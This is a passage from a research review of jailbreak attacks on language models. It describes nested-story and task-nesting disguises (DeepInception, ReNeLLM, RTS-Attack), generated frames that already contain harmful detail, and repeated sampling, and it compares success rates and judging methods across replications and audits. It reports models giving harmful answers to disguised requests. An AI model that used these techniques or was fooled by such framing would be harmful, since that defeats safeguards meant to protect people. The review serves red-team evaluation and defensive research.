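Llama 3's figure includes some harmful responses that an output filter deleted and replaced with refusals. Ntais counted these as successes, arguing that an attacker could read the text as it appeared, before the filter acted. This is reasonable for measuring whether the model's own training prevented harmful responses, but it overstates how often an ordinary user of the filtered service would get the answer.

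The test of transfer to new requests is weaker than it looks, because Ntais drew both the training and test requests from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates. Some of the "unseen" requests were probably close to ones the attacking model had trained on.

It is also unclear who judged the responses. According to the abstract, Claude Sonnet 4 scored them automatically, with human experts as a check. According to the methods section, people rated every response and Claude helped with the roughly 15% where they were unsure or disagreed. These procedures could produce noticeably different rates, especially for responses that sound harmful but contain little information.

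GPT-4 gave many responses of that kind. The attack succeeded on only 50.0% of cybersecurity requests to GPT-4, compared with 93.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. Ntais attributes the difference mainly to code that lacked the detail needed for practical use, rather than to outright refusals. Physical harm was again one of the harder categories on GPT-OSS-20B, with 15 successes in 27 requests. On Gemini, the attack succeeded more often for physical harm (40.7%) than for cybersecurity (25.0%), so the ordering that ReNeLLM found on all its targets doesn't hold for every model.

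### Frames that contain part of the answer

In the other study from that month, *Jailbreaking LLMs via Semantically Relevant Nested Scenarios with Targeted Toxic Knowledge*, Xu, Gao and Dou (2025) changed the content of the frame. They observed that ReNeLLM's tasks are unrelated to the subject of the request. In their method, RTS-Attack, a second model writes a realistic text on the request's subject and includes some harmful detail. The prompt asks the target to expand on what the text describes, without ever stating the harmful request.

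In the door code example, a user might paste in a report of a break-in where the intruder typed the name of a wading bird, and ask for a fuller account. The user never asks about the code, but has already supplied part of the answer.

Xu and colleagues tested all 520 AdvBench requests on six models from 2024. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The DeepInception column comes from earlier papers that used the same requests and the same kind of judge.

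| Model | RTS-Attack | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.9% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.7% | 53.7% |

The attack works almost equally well on every model, which is good evidence that it generalizes across models of that generation. Xu and colleagues report no direct-request baseline in this comparison, but they ran a more informative test, in which they kept the generated text and replaced the tailored instruction with the original harmful request. On a subset of 50 requests, success fell to between 4% and 10%. The two conditions used different numbers of requests, but the drop is far too large for that to explain it. These models usually refused when the prompt contained the harmful request, even within a relevant text. The surrounding text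 seems to matter mainly because it lets the attacker leave the request out.

The high rates are weaker evidence of how much the attacker gains. Xu and colleagues also had a model rate the generated texts for harmful knowledge, and the texts averaged 5.00 out of 5, where a 5 means the text already provides information someone could use immediately. If that rating is right, the attacker had a harmful answer before contacting the target. If it is too high, the GPT-4 judge may have scored the responses too high as well. Measuring the attacker's gain would have required scoring what each response added to its prompt.

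In a smaller comparison, again on 50 requests, attacks framed as realistic reports succeeded 94% of the time, and attacks framed in two fictional genres succeeded 86% and 84% of the time. The gap between the highest and lowest rates, 47 successes versus 42, could easily be chance, but the results still show that the frame doesn't have to be fiction.

### Generated frames and hand-written fiction

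DeepInception's single template looks dated in the RTS-Attack table, where its success rates range from 14% to 70%. The comparison is imperfect because Xu and colleagues copied those rates instead of rerunning DeepInception alongside their own attack. The rates are at least plausible, since GPT-4o's average rating under DeepInception was 2.42 out of 5 in the copied results, close to the 2.32 that Li and colleagues reported.

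Some of the advantage of generated frames probably comes from fitting each frame to its request, which people can also do by hand. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short stories by hand, each with a harmful procedure in the plot, and asked models to analyse the story's structure. The method combines nested fiction with task nesting. Across 26 models, the attack's success rate ranged from 33% to 94% and averaged 71.3%.

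Those figures are rough. The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether the average covers all 40 stories or only the ten most effective, and one response to each of 40 stories can't produce a rate of 94%, since 37 successes would be 92.5% and 38 would be 95%. The paper also has no direct-request baseline. As with RTS-Attack, the prompts contained some of the harmful material that the models then repeated or expanded. Even so, the range suggests that stories written for particular requests can work on many models without being generated by an attacking model.

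A fixed template makes results easier to interpret, because every request goes into the same frame and differences in success come from the request or the target. If a model writes a new frame each time, an attack may fail only because the frame was bad. Ntais's lower success rate on Gemini could reflect better safety training, or frames that suited GPT-OSS-20B and happened not to suit Gemini. The tests of generated attacks in ReNeLLM, Jailbreak Mimicry and RTS-Attack also didn't vary the number of layers, so the claim that a story within a story works better than a single story still depends on Li and colleagues' small tests.

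All these results come from the people who designed the attacks, except for Bugnot and colleagues' comparison of existing techniques. Designers can still show convincingly that a weakness exists. If a model refuses nearly all direct requests but answers most of the same requests inside a task, its training has failed to cover that task, whatever result the designers hoped for. For this purpose, it matters little whether the true success rate is 50% or 70%.

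The inventors' experiments are much weaker evidence of how common the weakness is. They choose the requests, the judge and the response budget, and they publish the version of the attack that worked best. A 58.9% success rate on AdvBench doesn't mean that 58.9% of harmful requests would succeed in general use, where people ask for other things and may never try such a disguise. A high rate also doesn't show why an attack works. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) criticizes research on scenario attacks in general for judging them mainly by outcome, without tracing the effect to particular scenarios inside the model.

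Disguising a harmful request can make the answer less useful even when the model doesn't refuse. In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) combined harmful requests with varying numbers of harmless tasks and measured how fully the responses carried out the harmful request. As the number of harmless tasks grew, several of the models tended to carry it out less fully.

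## Independent replications and the effect of the judge

Independent researchers have rerun DeepInception and ReNeLLM and found that both attacks work, but they disagree about how well. Published success rates for ReNeLLM on GPT-4 range from 38% to 72%. One set of DeepInception responses scored 78% with one judge and 0% with another.

### Rebuilding the attacks from their papers

In Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues used three AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. For each attack, one agent read the paper and wrote a specification, another turned it into code, and a third compared the two line by line and sent the code back for correction. For 22 of the attacks, the agents also had the original code. Fang and colleagues then ran each rebuilt attack under conditions as close as possible to the original ones, with the same requests, the same target model and, where feasible, the same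 judge. The target was GPT-4 for both DeepInception and ReNeLLM.

The rebuilt DeepInception scored 42.0%, against 41.6% in the original paper, and the rebuilt ReNeLLM scored 72.4%, against 58.9%. Across all 30 attacks the average difference was only +0.26 points, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the original to 20 above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. Fang and colleagues gave an extra round of repair to rebuilt attacks that fell more than 10 points short of the original, but had no matching check for attacks that scored too high. Repair raised the six worst cases by 8.6 points on average, so without it the overall difference would probably have been about −1.5 points, which is still small.

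DeepInception is very easy to reproduce because it is a fixed template, and its core takes 18 lines of code in both versions. Fang and colleagues checked four of the rebuilt attacks by hand and gave DeepInception full marks, finding no changes except two grammar corrections. The close match therefore shows mainly that the same text, sent to the same model, gets the same result. This makes a lucky run or an undisclosed step in the original experiment unlikely.

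The original 41.6% is a harmfulness score, but Fang and colleagues list both it and the 42.0% for their rebuilt attack as attack success rates. Their general policy was to follow each paper's own criterion. If they did so here, with the same 50 requests, the rebuilt attack scored 105 rating points and the original scored 104. If they instead counted successful requests, 42.0% means 21 out of 50, and the two figures measure different things and are close only by coincidence.

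ReNeLLM has more parts, and its replicated result differed more from the original. The rebuilt version keeps the rewriting loop, the limit on attempts, the stopping rule and nearly the exact wording of the prompts, but it holds constant a sampling setting that the original varied from call to call. The model targeted by the search may also matter. Ding and colleagues searched on Claude-2, so a version that searched on GPT-4 directly should do better.

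A further experiment suggests that the 13.5-point gap means little. Fang and colleagues rebuilt ReNeLLM five more times, replacing or removing one of the three agents each time, and the resulting attacks scored 54%, 56%, 58%, 64% and 66%. The original 58.9% falls in the middle of that range. Each rate appears to come from 50 requests, so some of the spread is chance, but small choices in the code probably account for some of it too.

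Such choices can greatly affect the measured success rate. For five other attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers reported 77.0%. A lower rate in a replication based only on the paper therefore does not show that the published rate was wrong.

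A faithful reproduction also repeats the original experiment's weaknesses. If the judge counted vague stories as successes in the first experiment, it will do so again in the second. Researchers have to use a different judge to find out whether the original success rates were too high.

### Reruns with a common judge

*EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare many attacks under the same conditions. It tested eleven attacks on ten models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge throughout. The models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but they are useful for comparison with the attack designers' own results from the same period.

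| Model | DeepInception, Zhou and colleagues | ReNeLLM, Zhou and colleagues | ReNeLLM, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 87% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 38% | 58.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8% | 31% | 51.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 69% | 50.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 29% | 77% | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 17% | 87% | – |
| ChatGLM3 | 33% | 86% | – |
| Qwen-7B | 58% | 70% | – |
| InternLM-7B | 36% | 67% | – |
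| Mistral-7B | 40% | 90% | – |
| Average of ten | 32% | 70% | – |

For ReNeLLM, the two studies report nearly the same rate on GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues' rates are about 20 points lower on GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B, but 19 points higher on Llama-2-13B. A stricter judge can't explain all of these differences, because it would lower every rate. Differences in the search probably contributed as well.

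DeepInception did much worse than ReNeLLM on average. In Li and colleagues' paper, Vicuna was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 according to GPT-4's ratings, but here GPT-3.5 was more than twice as vulnerable as either version of Vicuna. This may be because Vicuna accepted the story as readily as GPT-3.5 but wrote less useful content, which a judge that requires a real answer would score lower. The larger versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna were also slightly less vulnerable to DeepInception than the smaller ones. That counts against Li and colleagues' conjecture that more capable models are more vulnerable to nested stories, though GPT-3.5's high rate fits it.

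*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports more recent ReNeLLM results for six models, with two success rates for each. Judging by their labels, one rate is for a single try and the other for the maximum number of queries. The single-try rate was 51.75% on Llama 2, close to what Ding and colleagues found for the 7B version, but only 63.25% on GPT-3.5, well below the 87% in both earlier studies. On GPT-4o it was 55.75%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, at 3.25%.

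### The ten-model comparison

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The models range from Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some scores are 0%, which DeepInception's own scale doesn't allow, so this comparison clearly uses a true success rate.

Every attack, including DeepInception and ReNeLLM, succeeded on at least 50% of requests to GPT-3.5. On GPT-5.1, DeepInception scored 0%, as did five other attacks, including AIM, an old role-play prompt. The 30 attacks still averaged 29.5% on GPT-5.1, and the best reached 94%. AIM and DeepInception are both fixed texts that had been public for years, so OpenAI could have trained its models against them specifically. The DeepInception template no longer works on GPT-5.1, but a new nested story might still succeed.

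ReNeLLM is one of five sampling attacks in the comparison. The five averaged 50.9% on GPT-5.1, but most of that came from two versions of one attack, JailCon, which scored 94% and 90%. The other three, including ReNeLLM, must have averaged about 23.5%.

Half of the 30 attacks scored 0% against GPT-OSS-120B, and the average was 9.1%. The two strongest were Mousetrap, which hides the request behind a series of decoding steps and reached 82%, and RTS-Attack, which uses realistic reports and reached 51.1%. The other 28 averaged 5%. RTS-Attack was much weaker here than on the 2024 models that Xu and colleagues tested.

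*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that published success rates may not hold under its conditions, because the models in the original publications may have been easier to attack than newer ones. The benchmark is itself biased towards higher success rates, since its developers tried each attack in several configurations on three models and kept the ones that succeeded most often. They acknowledge that one of those models was also used in the final test, which may have made it look more vulnerable than it is.

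### One set of stories, three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changed the judge and kept the rest of the experiment the same. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and the more recent Qwen3-8B), using the usual set of 50 AdvBench requests. They also sent each request directly, with no attack. Each result then went to three judges:

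- *Keyword matching* counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A *fine-tuned classifier* gives each response a risk score. Its developers trained it on pairs of responses in which people had preferred one for being more helpful and less harmful.
- *StrongREJECT's criteria*, applied by the language model Qwen3-30B, measure whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

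| Judge | Prompt | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | DeepInception | 48% | 78% | 72% |
| Keyword matching | Direct request | 0% | 30% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | DeepInception | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Direct request | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT's criteria | DeepInception | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| StrongREJECT's criteria | Direct request | 0% | 24% | 0% |

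DeepInception produced one response per request in this test, so the judges all scored the same response. For attacks that produce several, a separate scoring model picked the response that the classifier judged, while keyword matching counted a success if any response passed. The DeepInception rows are therefore a cleaner comparison of judges than most of the study.

DeepInception's rank among the eight attacks also depends on the judge. Averaged over the three models, it tied for fourth by keyword matching, came last by the classifier and came second by StrongREJECT's criteria. There are respectable reasons to use each judge, and the choice could change a researcher's conclusion about whether nested fiction is a strong attack.

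By StrongREJECT's criteria, DeepInception succeeded on 16 of 50 requests to Vicuna (32%), but direct requests already succeeded on 12 (24%). Chance could easily produce a difference of four requests. Llama 2 and Qwen3 answered none of the direct requests but answered 15 and 25 of the nested ones, respectively, so the story clearly made a difference on those models. Success rates need to be compared with a baseline of direct requests, because the DeepInception row alone would suggest that the attack worked about equally well on Llama 2 and Vicuna.

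The classifier's zeros are doubtful. It counted no successes in 150 DeepInception responses, while the model applying StrongREJECT's criteria counted 56. For a different attack, which translates each request into a language with little training data and translates the reply back, the classifier counted 62.7% of cases as successes, compared with 96.0% for keyword matching and 2.7% for StrongREJECT's criteria. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses chosen for the classifier and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. The classifier may be reacting to text that sounds like a harmful request, and a scene between fictional characters often doesn't sound like one.

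Nguyen and colleagues avoid saying which judge is right. Two judges can disagree because they define success differently or because one of them makes more mistakes, and the rates alone don't show which explanation applies. They also ran the full experiment only once and claim no statistical significance for the differences.

### How StrongREJECT scores a response

The scoring rule comes from *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), written in response to papers that claimed near-perfect success rates for attacks that produced useless responses. One paper had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the beginning of a response that seemed to give dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

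Their judge, a language model, sees the original harmful request and the response. It decides whether the response is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific it is (*s*) and how convincing it is (*c*), each from 1 to 5. The score rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, averages them and sets the result to zero for a refusal:

*z* = (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

Subtracting 2 means that a response with the lowest rating on both counts gets 0, the same as a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues count a response as a success if *z* is above 0.5.

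Suppose the chatbot from the door-code example writes a story in which the night porter tells his new colleague that the code is "a bird you might see by a river". The chatbot has not refused, so *r* = 0. The hint is rather vague but the scene is believable, so a judge might give *s* = 2 and *c* = 4. The score is (2 + 4 − 2) / 8 = 0.5, which just misses the threshold. If the judge gave *c* = 5 instead, the score would be 0.625 and the response would count as a success. StrongREJECT's instructions tell the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which makes the second outcome more likely.

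In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the judge had nine possible scores but treated almost every Qwen3 story as either a complete answer or no answer at all. The 50 DeepInception responses from Qwen3 averaged 0.4975, for a total of 24.875 points, which is nearly a full point for each of the 25 successes if all the failures scored zero. Vicuna's stories were less clear-cut, since its 16 successes averaged at most 0.84.

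Nguyen and colleagues report that the thesis behind their paper printed the formula without the rescaling step, but their published average scores suggest that they used the rescaled version. All of these averages are exact multiples of 1/400, which is what 50 scores in steps of one eighth would give. Without rescaling, dividing the average rating by 5 would give scores in steps of one tenth, and several of the published averages would be impossible.

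### Why stories are hard to judge

A story written in response to a prompt rarely contains a refusal phrase, so it usually passes keyword matching whether or not it contains anything harmful. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, 99 of the 150 DeepInception responses contained no refusal phrase, but only 56 responses met StrongREJECT's criteria, so at least 43 of the 99 failed to give a specific, convincing answer. On Vicuna, the same was true of at least 23 of the 39 responses without a refusal phrase. Keyword matching can also mistake a story for a refusal, for instance if a character says "I can't help you with that".

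A judge that assesses a response's content has to notice when a vivid scene omits a step the reader would need. DeepInception's closing summary makes this easier, but only if the model reaches the summary.

Invented detail is even harder to detect. The code in the "swordfish" story is wrong, but the story is specific and convincing enough that it could earn *s* = 5 and *c* = 5, for the maximum score of 1, because StrongREJECT's formula has no term for accuracy. A judge with enough knowledge may find a false answer unconvincing, but Nguyen and colleagues note that a response can look specific and convincing while being wrong or impossible to carry out. Souly and colleagues reduced this problem in their set of 313 requests by choosing questions whose answers a person could check online within an hour. The DeepInception results above use AdvBench, which does not ensure that answers can be checked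 this way.

StrongREJECT's instructions address creative writing in one place. The judge should normally ignore disclaimers and warnings, but should rate a piece of creative writing as less convincing if it contains them. This makes sense when the harmful request is for a piece of writing, such as a defamatory letter, since a warning in the middle would spoil it. It is less clear what the judge should do when the request is for instructions presented within a story, since a note at the end saying that the events are fictional would not make the instructions less useful.

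The plot may also affect the quality of the content. In two experiments designed to separate willingness to answer from ability, Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. If nested stories have the same effect, many responses will be real attempts at a harmful answer that contain errors, the kind of response that judges have difficulty scoring.

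### How often judges agree with people

Zhou and colleagues checked five judges against 400 responses that people had labelled.

| Judge | Labels matched | Successes recognised | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 66.8% | 74.0% | 40.2% |
| Llama Guard | 79.8% | 64.3% | 5.4% |
| ChatGPT | 85.5% | 85.7% | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 90.5% | 84.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.5% | 94.4% | 7.4% |

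The right-hand column matters most when an attack rarely works. Nguyen and colleagues give the general relation. If an attack's true success rate is *α*, a judge that recognises a share *TPR* of the successes and wrongly passes a share *FPR* of the failures will report

*TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*)

An attack with a true success rate of 10% would score 43.6% with the refusal-phrase judge in the table and 16.1% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. If a judge mislabels one attack's failures as successes more often than another's, it can also rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

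Souly and colleagues used a larger sample of 1,361 responses from four models, one of which had been trained further to remove its refusals. Five people rated the responses, and the median rating was taken as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, checking for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average and tended to rank the attacks in the reverse of the human order (correlation −0.39). A five-point harmfulness rating by GPT-4, the general kind of judge Li and colleagues used, overstated success by 0.21 and had a ranking correlation of only 0.16. StrongREJECT's own judge, running on GPT-4o mini, overstated success by 0.01 and had a correlation of 0.85. HarmBench, another classifier from 2024, did almost as well.

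This is a good reason to trust the StrongREJECT rows in Nguyen and colleagues' table more than the others, but the support is indirect. They replaced GPT-4o mini with Qwen3-30B, and they point out that the original checks may not hold for a different model following the same instructions. Qwen3-30B also helped write the prompts for one rival attack and guided the search in another, though it had no role in DeepInception.

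It is also unclear how well any of these accuracy figures apply to nested fiction. Zhou and colleagues don't break down each judge's error rates by attack. Souly and colleagues took their 17 attacks from social media and earlier papers, and their main description mentions translation but not nested stories. Nguyen and colleagues included DeepInception but had no human labels for its responses. Instead, they informally read responses to repeated direct requests and judged that 42% of requests had succeeded, compared with 50% by StrongREJECT's criteria. That is encouraging, but a judge that is accurate on plain answers may be less accurate on answers within a story.

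### The effect of the response budget

If each response to a request has the same chance *p* of success, and the responses are independent, an attack with a response budget of *K* succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

Real attacks gain less from extra tries than this formula predicts. ReNeLLM succeeded on 58.9% of requests to GPT-4 with one prompt. Six independent tries at that rate should succeed on 1 − 0.411⁶, or 99.5%, of requests, leaving two or three failures among 520. Ding and colleagues observed 96.0%, or about 21 failures.

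The formula goes wrong because it treats every request as equally difficult. Suppose that 19 of the 520 requests never work and the others succeed 61% of the time. The average for a single try is still 58.9%, but the rate after six tries is 96.0%, as observed, because the 19 fail on every try. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but varying difficulty always makes the result lower than the formula predicts. The published figures by category are consistent with this. The success rate for requests involving physical harm rose from 41.0% with one prompt to 82.1% with six, whereas the formula predicts 95.8%. The six prompts for a request are also variations on the same disguises, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

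Nguyen and colleagues showed that the number of responses each of two attacks is allowed can determine which one scores higher. In their main test on Vicuna, DeepInception got one response per request and scored 32% by StrongREJECT's criteria. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64%, but it could run five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 responses. When they limited each attack to five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%.

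The reversal doesn't show that DeepInception is the better attack. Rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its responses, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two losses. Matching the number of responses also doesn't equalize computation, because rewriting has to call a model to produce each new version. Fang and colleagues had the same difficulty and gave each attack the budget from its own paper. They then measured how much text each attack used, and found that ReNeLLM achieved competitive success rates with much less text than PAIR.

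DeepInception's 66% also lacks a proper baseline, because it allowed five responses per request, while the 24% success rate for direct requests to Vicuna allowed only one. If the tries were independent, direct requests would succeed 75% of the time with five responses, more often than the nested story did. The true figure would be lower, for the same reason that ReNeLLM fell short of its prediction, but someone would have to send the plain requests five times to find out how much of the 66% comes from the story. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such a matched baseline, though they didn't run it for this comparison.

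They ran a more extreme version on Llama 2, sending each of the 50 direct requests 100 times at the software's default randomness setting. With one response per request, Llama 2 had answered none of them. With 100 responses each, keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the fine-tuned classifier for 80% of requests, and StrongREJECT's criteria for 50%.

Allowing more attempts per request increases false successes as well as the attacker's chances of a real one. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses would pass at least one of 100 responses for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Some responses that judges accepted here were incoherent text containing words from the request. The informal reading found real successes for 42% of requests, which suggests that most of the 50% success rate measured with StrongREJECT is genuine.

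DeepInception was the stronger attack per response, although asking plainly 100 times succeeded on a larger share of requests. Plain asking succeeded on half the requests by StrongREJECT's criteria, compared with the 30% that DeepInception achieved on Llama 2. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 50% after 100 tries would mean that about 0.7% of individual responses succeeded, against 30% for the nested story.

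## Tests on recent open and closed models

Researchers have rarely run the original DeepInception prompt on recent models. GPT-5.1, on which Fang and colleagues measured 0%, is the newest closed model tested with it in any study discussed here. None of the tests below ran it on a closed model from 2026. They used new prompts, some containing a story or an unfinished document, so they can show whether this kind of disguise still works but provide little evidence about the DeepInception template itself.

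### One combined prompt on 23 models

A researcher tested a single prompt on 23 models from seven providers and reported in a 2026 forum post that it worked on many of them. The prompt combines a fictional or synthetic-data frame with other known techniques. The researcher withheld its wording.

The test used ClearHarm, a set of 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Each model received every request twice, once directly and once inside the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses by StrongREJECT's criteria, and only a perfect score counted as a success. This rule is much stricter than that of Nguyen and colleagues, who accepted anything above 0.5. It excludes vague stories but not convincing ones with invented details.

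The prompt succeeded about 100% of the time on the DeepSeek models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It never succeeded on three newer Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a closed model, so being closed wasn't enough to stop the attack.

Zero successes in 179 requests could still mean a true success rate of up to about 2%. More importantly, the researcher began reporting the prompt to developers in September 2025, so the makers of newer models may have trained or filtered against it. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when the researcher first tried it that autumn, but Grok models resisted the prompt much better in later tests. The researcher could not confirm whether the developer had targeted this prompt specifically.

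Opus 4.6 also answered 15 of the direct requests, usually noting that the information was public, but it answered none of the same requests when they were placed inside the prompt. The disguise made the model less likely to answer, perhaps because the prompt looked more suspicious than a plain question.

The researcher then removed the prompt's six components one at a time, with the models' reasoning turned off. Removing the most important component lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 49 points, to 47%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing another component made no difference on any model. The post numbers the components instead of naming them, so readers can't tell how much the fictional frame contributed.

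The main results come from one run with one model as judge. The researcher had a coding agent look for at least one clear success in every configuration with a nonzero success rate. This guards against a rate made up entirely of judging errors, but it doesn't measure how often the judge was wrong. The contrast between 0% and 100% is too large for ordinary judging errors to explain, but the intermediate rates are less certain.

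### The effect of reasoning

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the forum test ran most of its models both with and without this reasoning. With reasoning, the success rate fell from 99.4% (178 requests) to 23.5% (42 requests) on Kimi K2.5, and from about 20% to zero on its successor, Kimi K3. K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning traces. Without reasoning, a model has to start answering before it can work out what the prompt is for.

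Reasoning didn't help the Gemini 2.5 models, which seem to have accepted the frame at once and used the extra text to plan a more detailed harmful answer. Reasoning made the Gemini 3 and 3.1 models more resistant, though they remained vulnerable. Google may have changed how it trains models to reason about safety between these generations, which would explain the opposite effects.

Kimi K2.5's remaining failures also suggest that more reasoning isn't always safer. In the 42 cases where it still complied, it used about two and a half times as much reasoning, sometimes arguing that the information was already public.

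On a closed service, reasoning may also help by giving the developer's monitors more text to check. A lower attack success rate with reasoning turned on could therefore come from better judgement by the model, better monitoring or both.

### FAR.AI's audit of closed models

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI tested closed models with a much wider range of prompts. The team assembled 67 building blocks from published jailbreaks and a few of its own. These include narrative and role-play frames, and a technical document with gaps for the model to fill, which is a form of task nesting.

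Timm and colleagues combined the building blocks into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They first tested every attack on eight requests in each area. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72. They called an attack a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in one area.

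| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two cost figures come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They are statistical lower bounds because the search found nothing on either model. All four figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The audit also found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

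The tester's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46.2% and 1.8%. Testing only random combinations therefore greatly underestimates what a skilled attacker could do to a vulnerable model.

A model may still have given harmful answers even if the tests found no universal jailbreaks. The definition is demanding, and the automated judges made it harder to meet. In a check against 600 human labels, the judges counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, one that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the threshold.

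For biological requests, the judges missed about a third of the successes. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. Ten attacks still counted as universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the judges must have missed successes more often for some attacks than for others. Grok 4.5 had none, but the missed successes make the drop from ten to zero weaker evidence of an improvement than it seems.

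The audit doesn't give a separate result for fictional frames. Its charts show how much each building block raises the success rate, but they label the techniques with numbers instead of names. The audit also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so it doesn't cover the repeated rewriting that ReNeLLM uses.

Timm and colleagues adapted most of the published techniques because they expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts. Such patching may be why DeepInception failed on GPT-5.1.

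Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may also be less robust outside the areas the audit covered. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse.

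The audit does not cover Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The natural place to look for results on those two would be the developers' system cards, which accompany new models and describe their safety tests, but this comparison does not use them.

### Conflicting results for DeepSeek

The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks almost defenceless in some tests and fairly robust in another. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area they tested, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes. The success rate in the forum test was also about 100%. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the model to draft harmful requests for their audit.

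By contrast, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to direct ones, as did two other large models, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6. The benchmark covers eight open-weight models and 264 requests, with results from eleven attacks. Across all eight models, however, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for direct requests to 18.65% under attack.

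These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. The benchmark averages over many attacks, including old ones that newer models may detect, so one highly effective prompt would have little effect on the result. Struppek and colleagues and the forum researcher report results for attacks that work well on this model. A determined attacker can try several prompts and keep the best one, so the higher figures are a better guide to what such a person could get from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

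The results also differed greatly between small and large models. The three smallest models became about 21 points less safe under attack, so, given the overall average, the five larger ones must have averaged almost no change. The larger models may have been better at recognising known jailbreaks. The benchmark's developers also suggest that models may have failed to understand the disguised request, that the judge may have made errors, or that models may have refused because of the prompt's form rather than its content. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would look robust on this test but might also refuse harmless stories.

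Role-play and template attacks were among the most effective in the benchmark, along with attacks that put the request in a structured format. The benchmark doesn't publish the names of its attacks, so it's unclear whether any used nested fiction. One category, "content framing and deception", has no results because the judge could not evaluate its attack properly.

### Verse without nesting

Attackers can also disguise a request without putting it inside another story or task. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote requests as poems and tested them on 25 models. The Indian Express reported that poetry had fooled 31 systems, but that number matches a later study by the same group, not this one.

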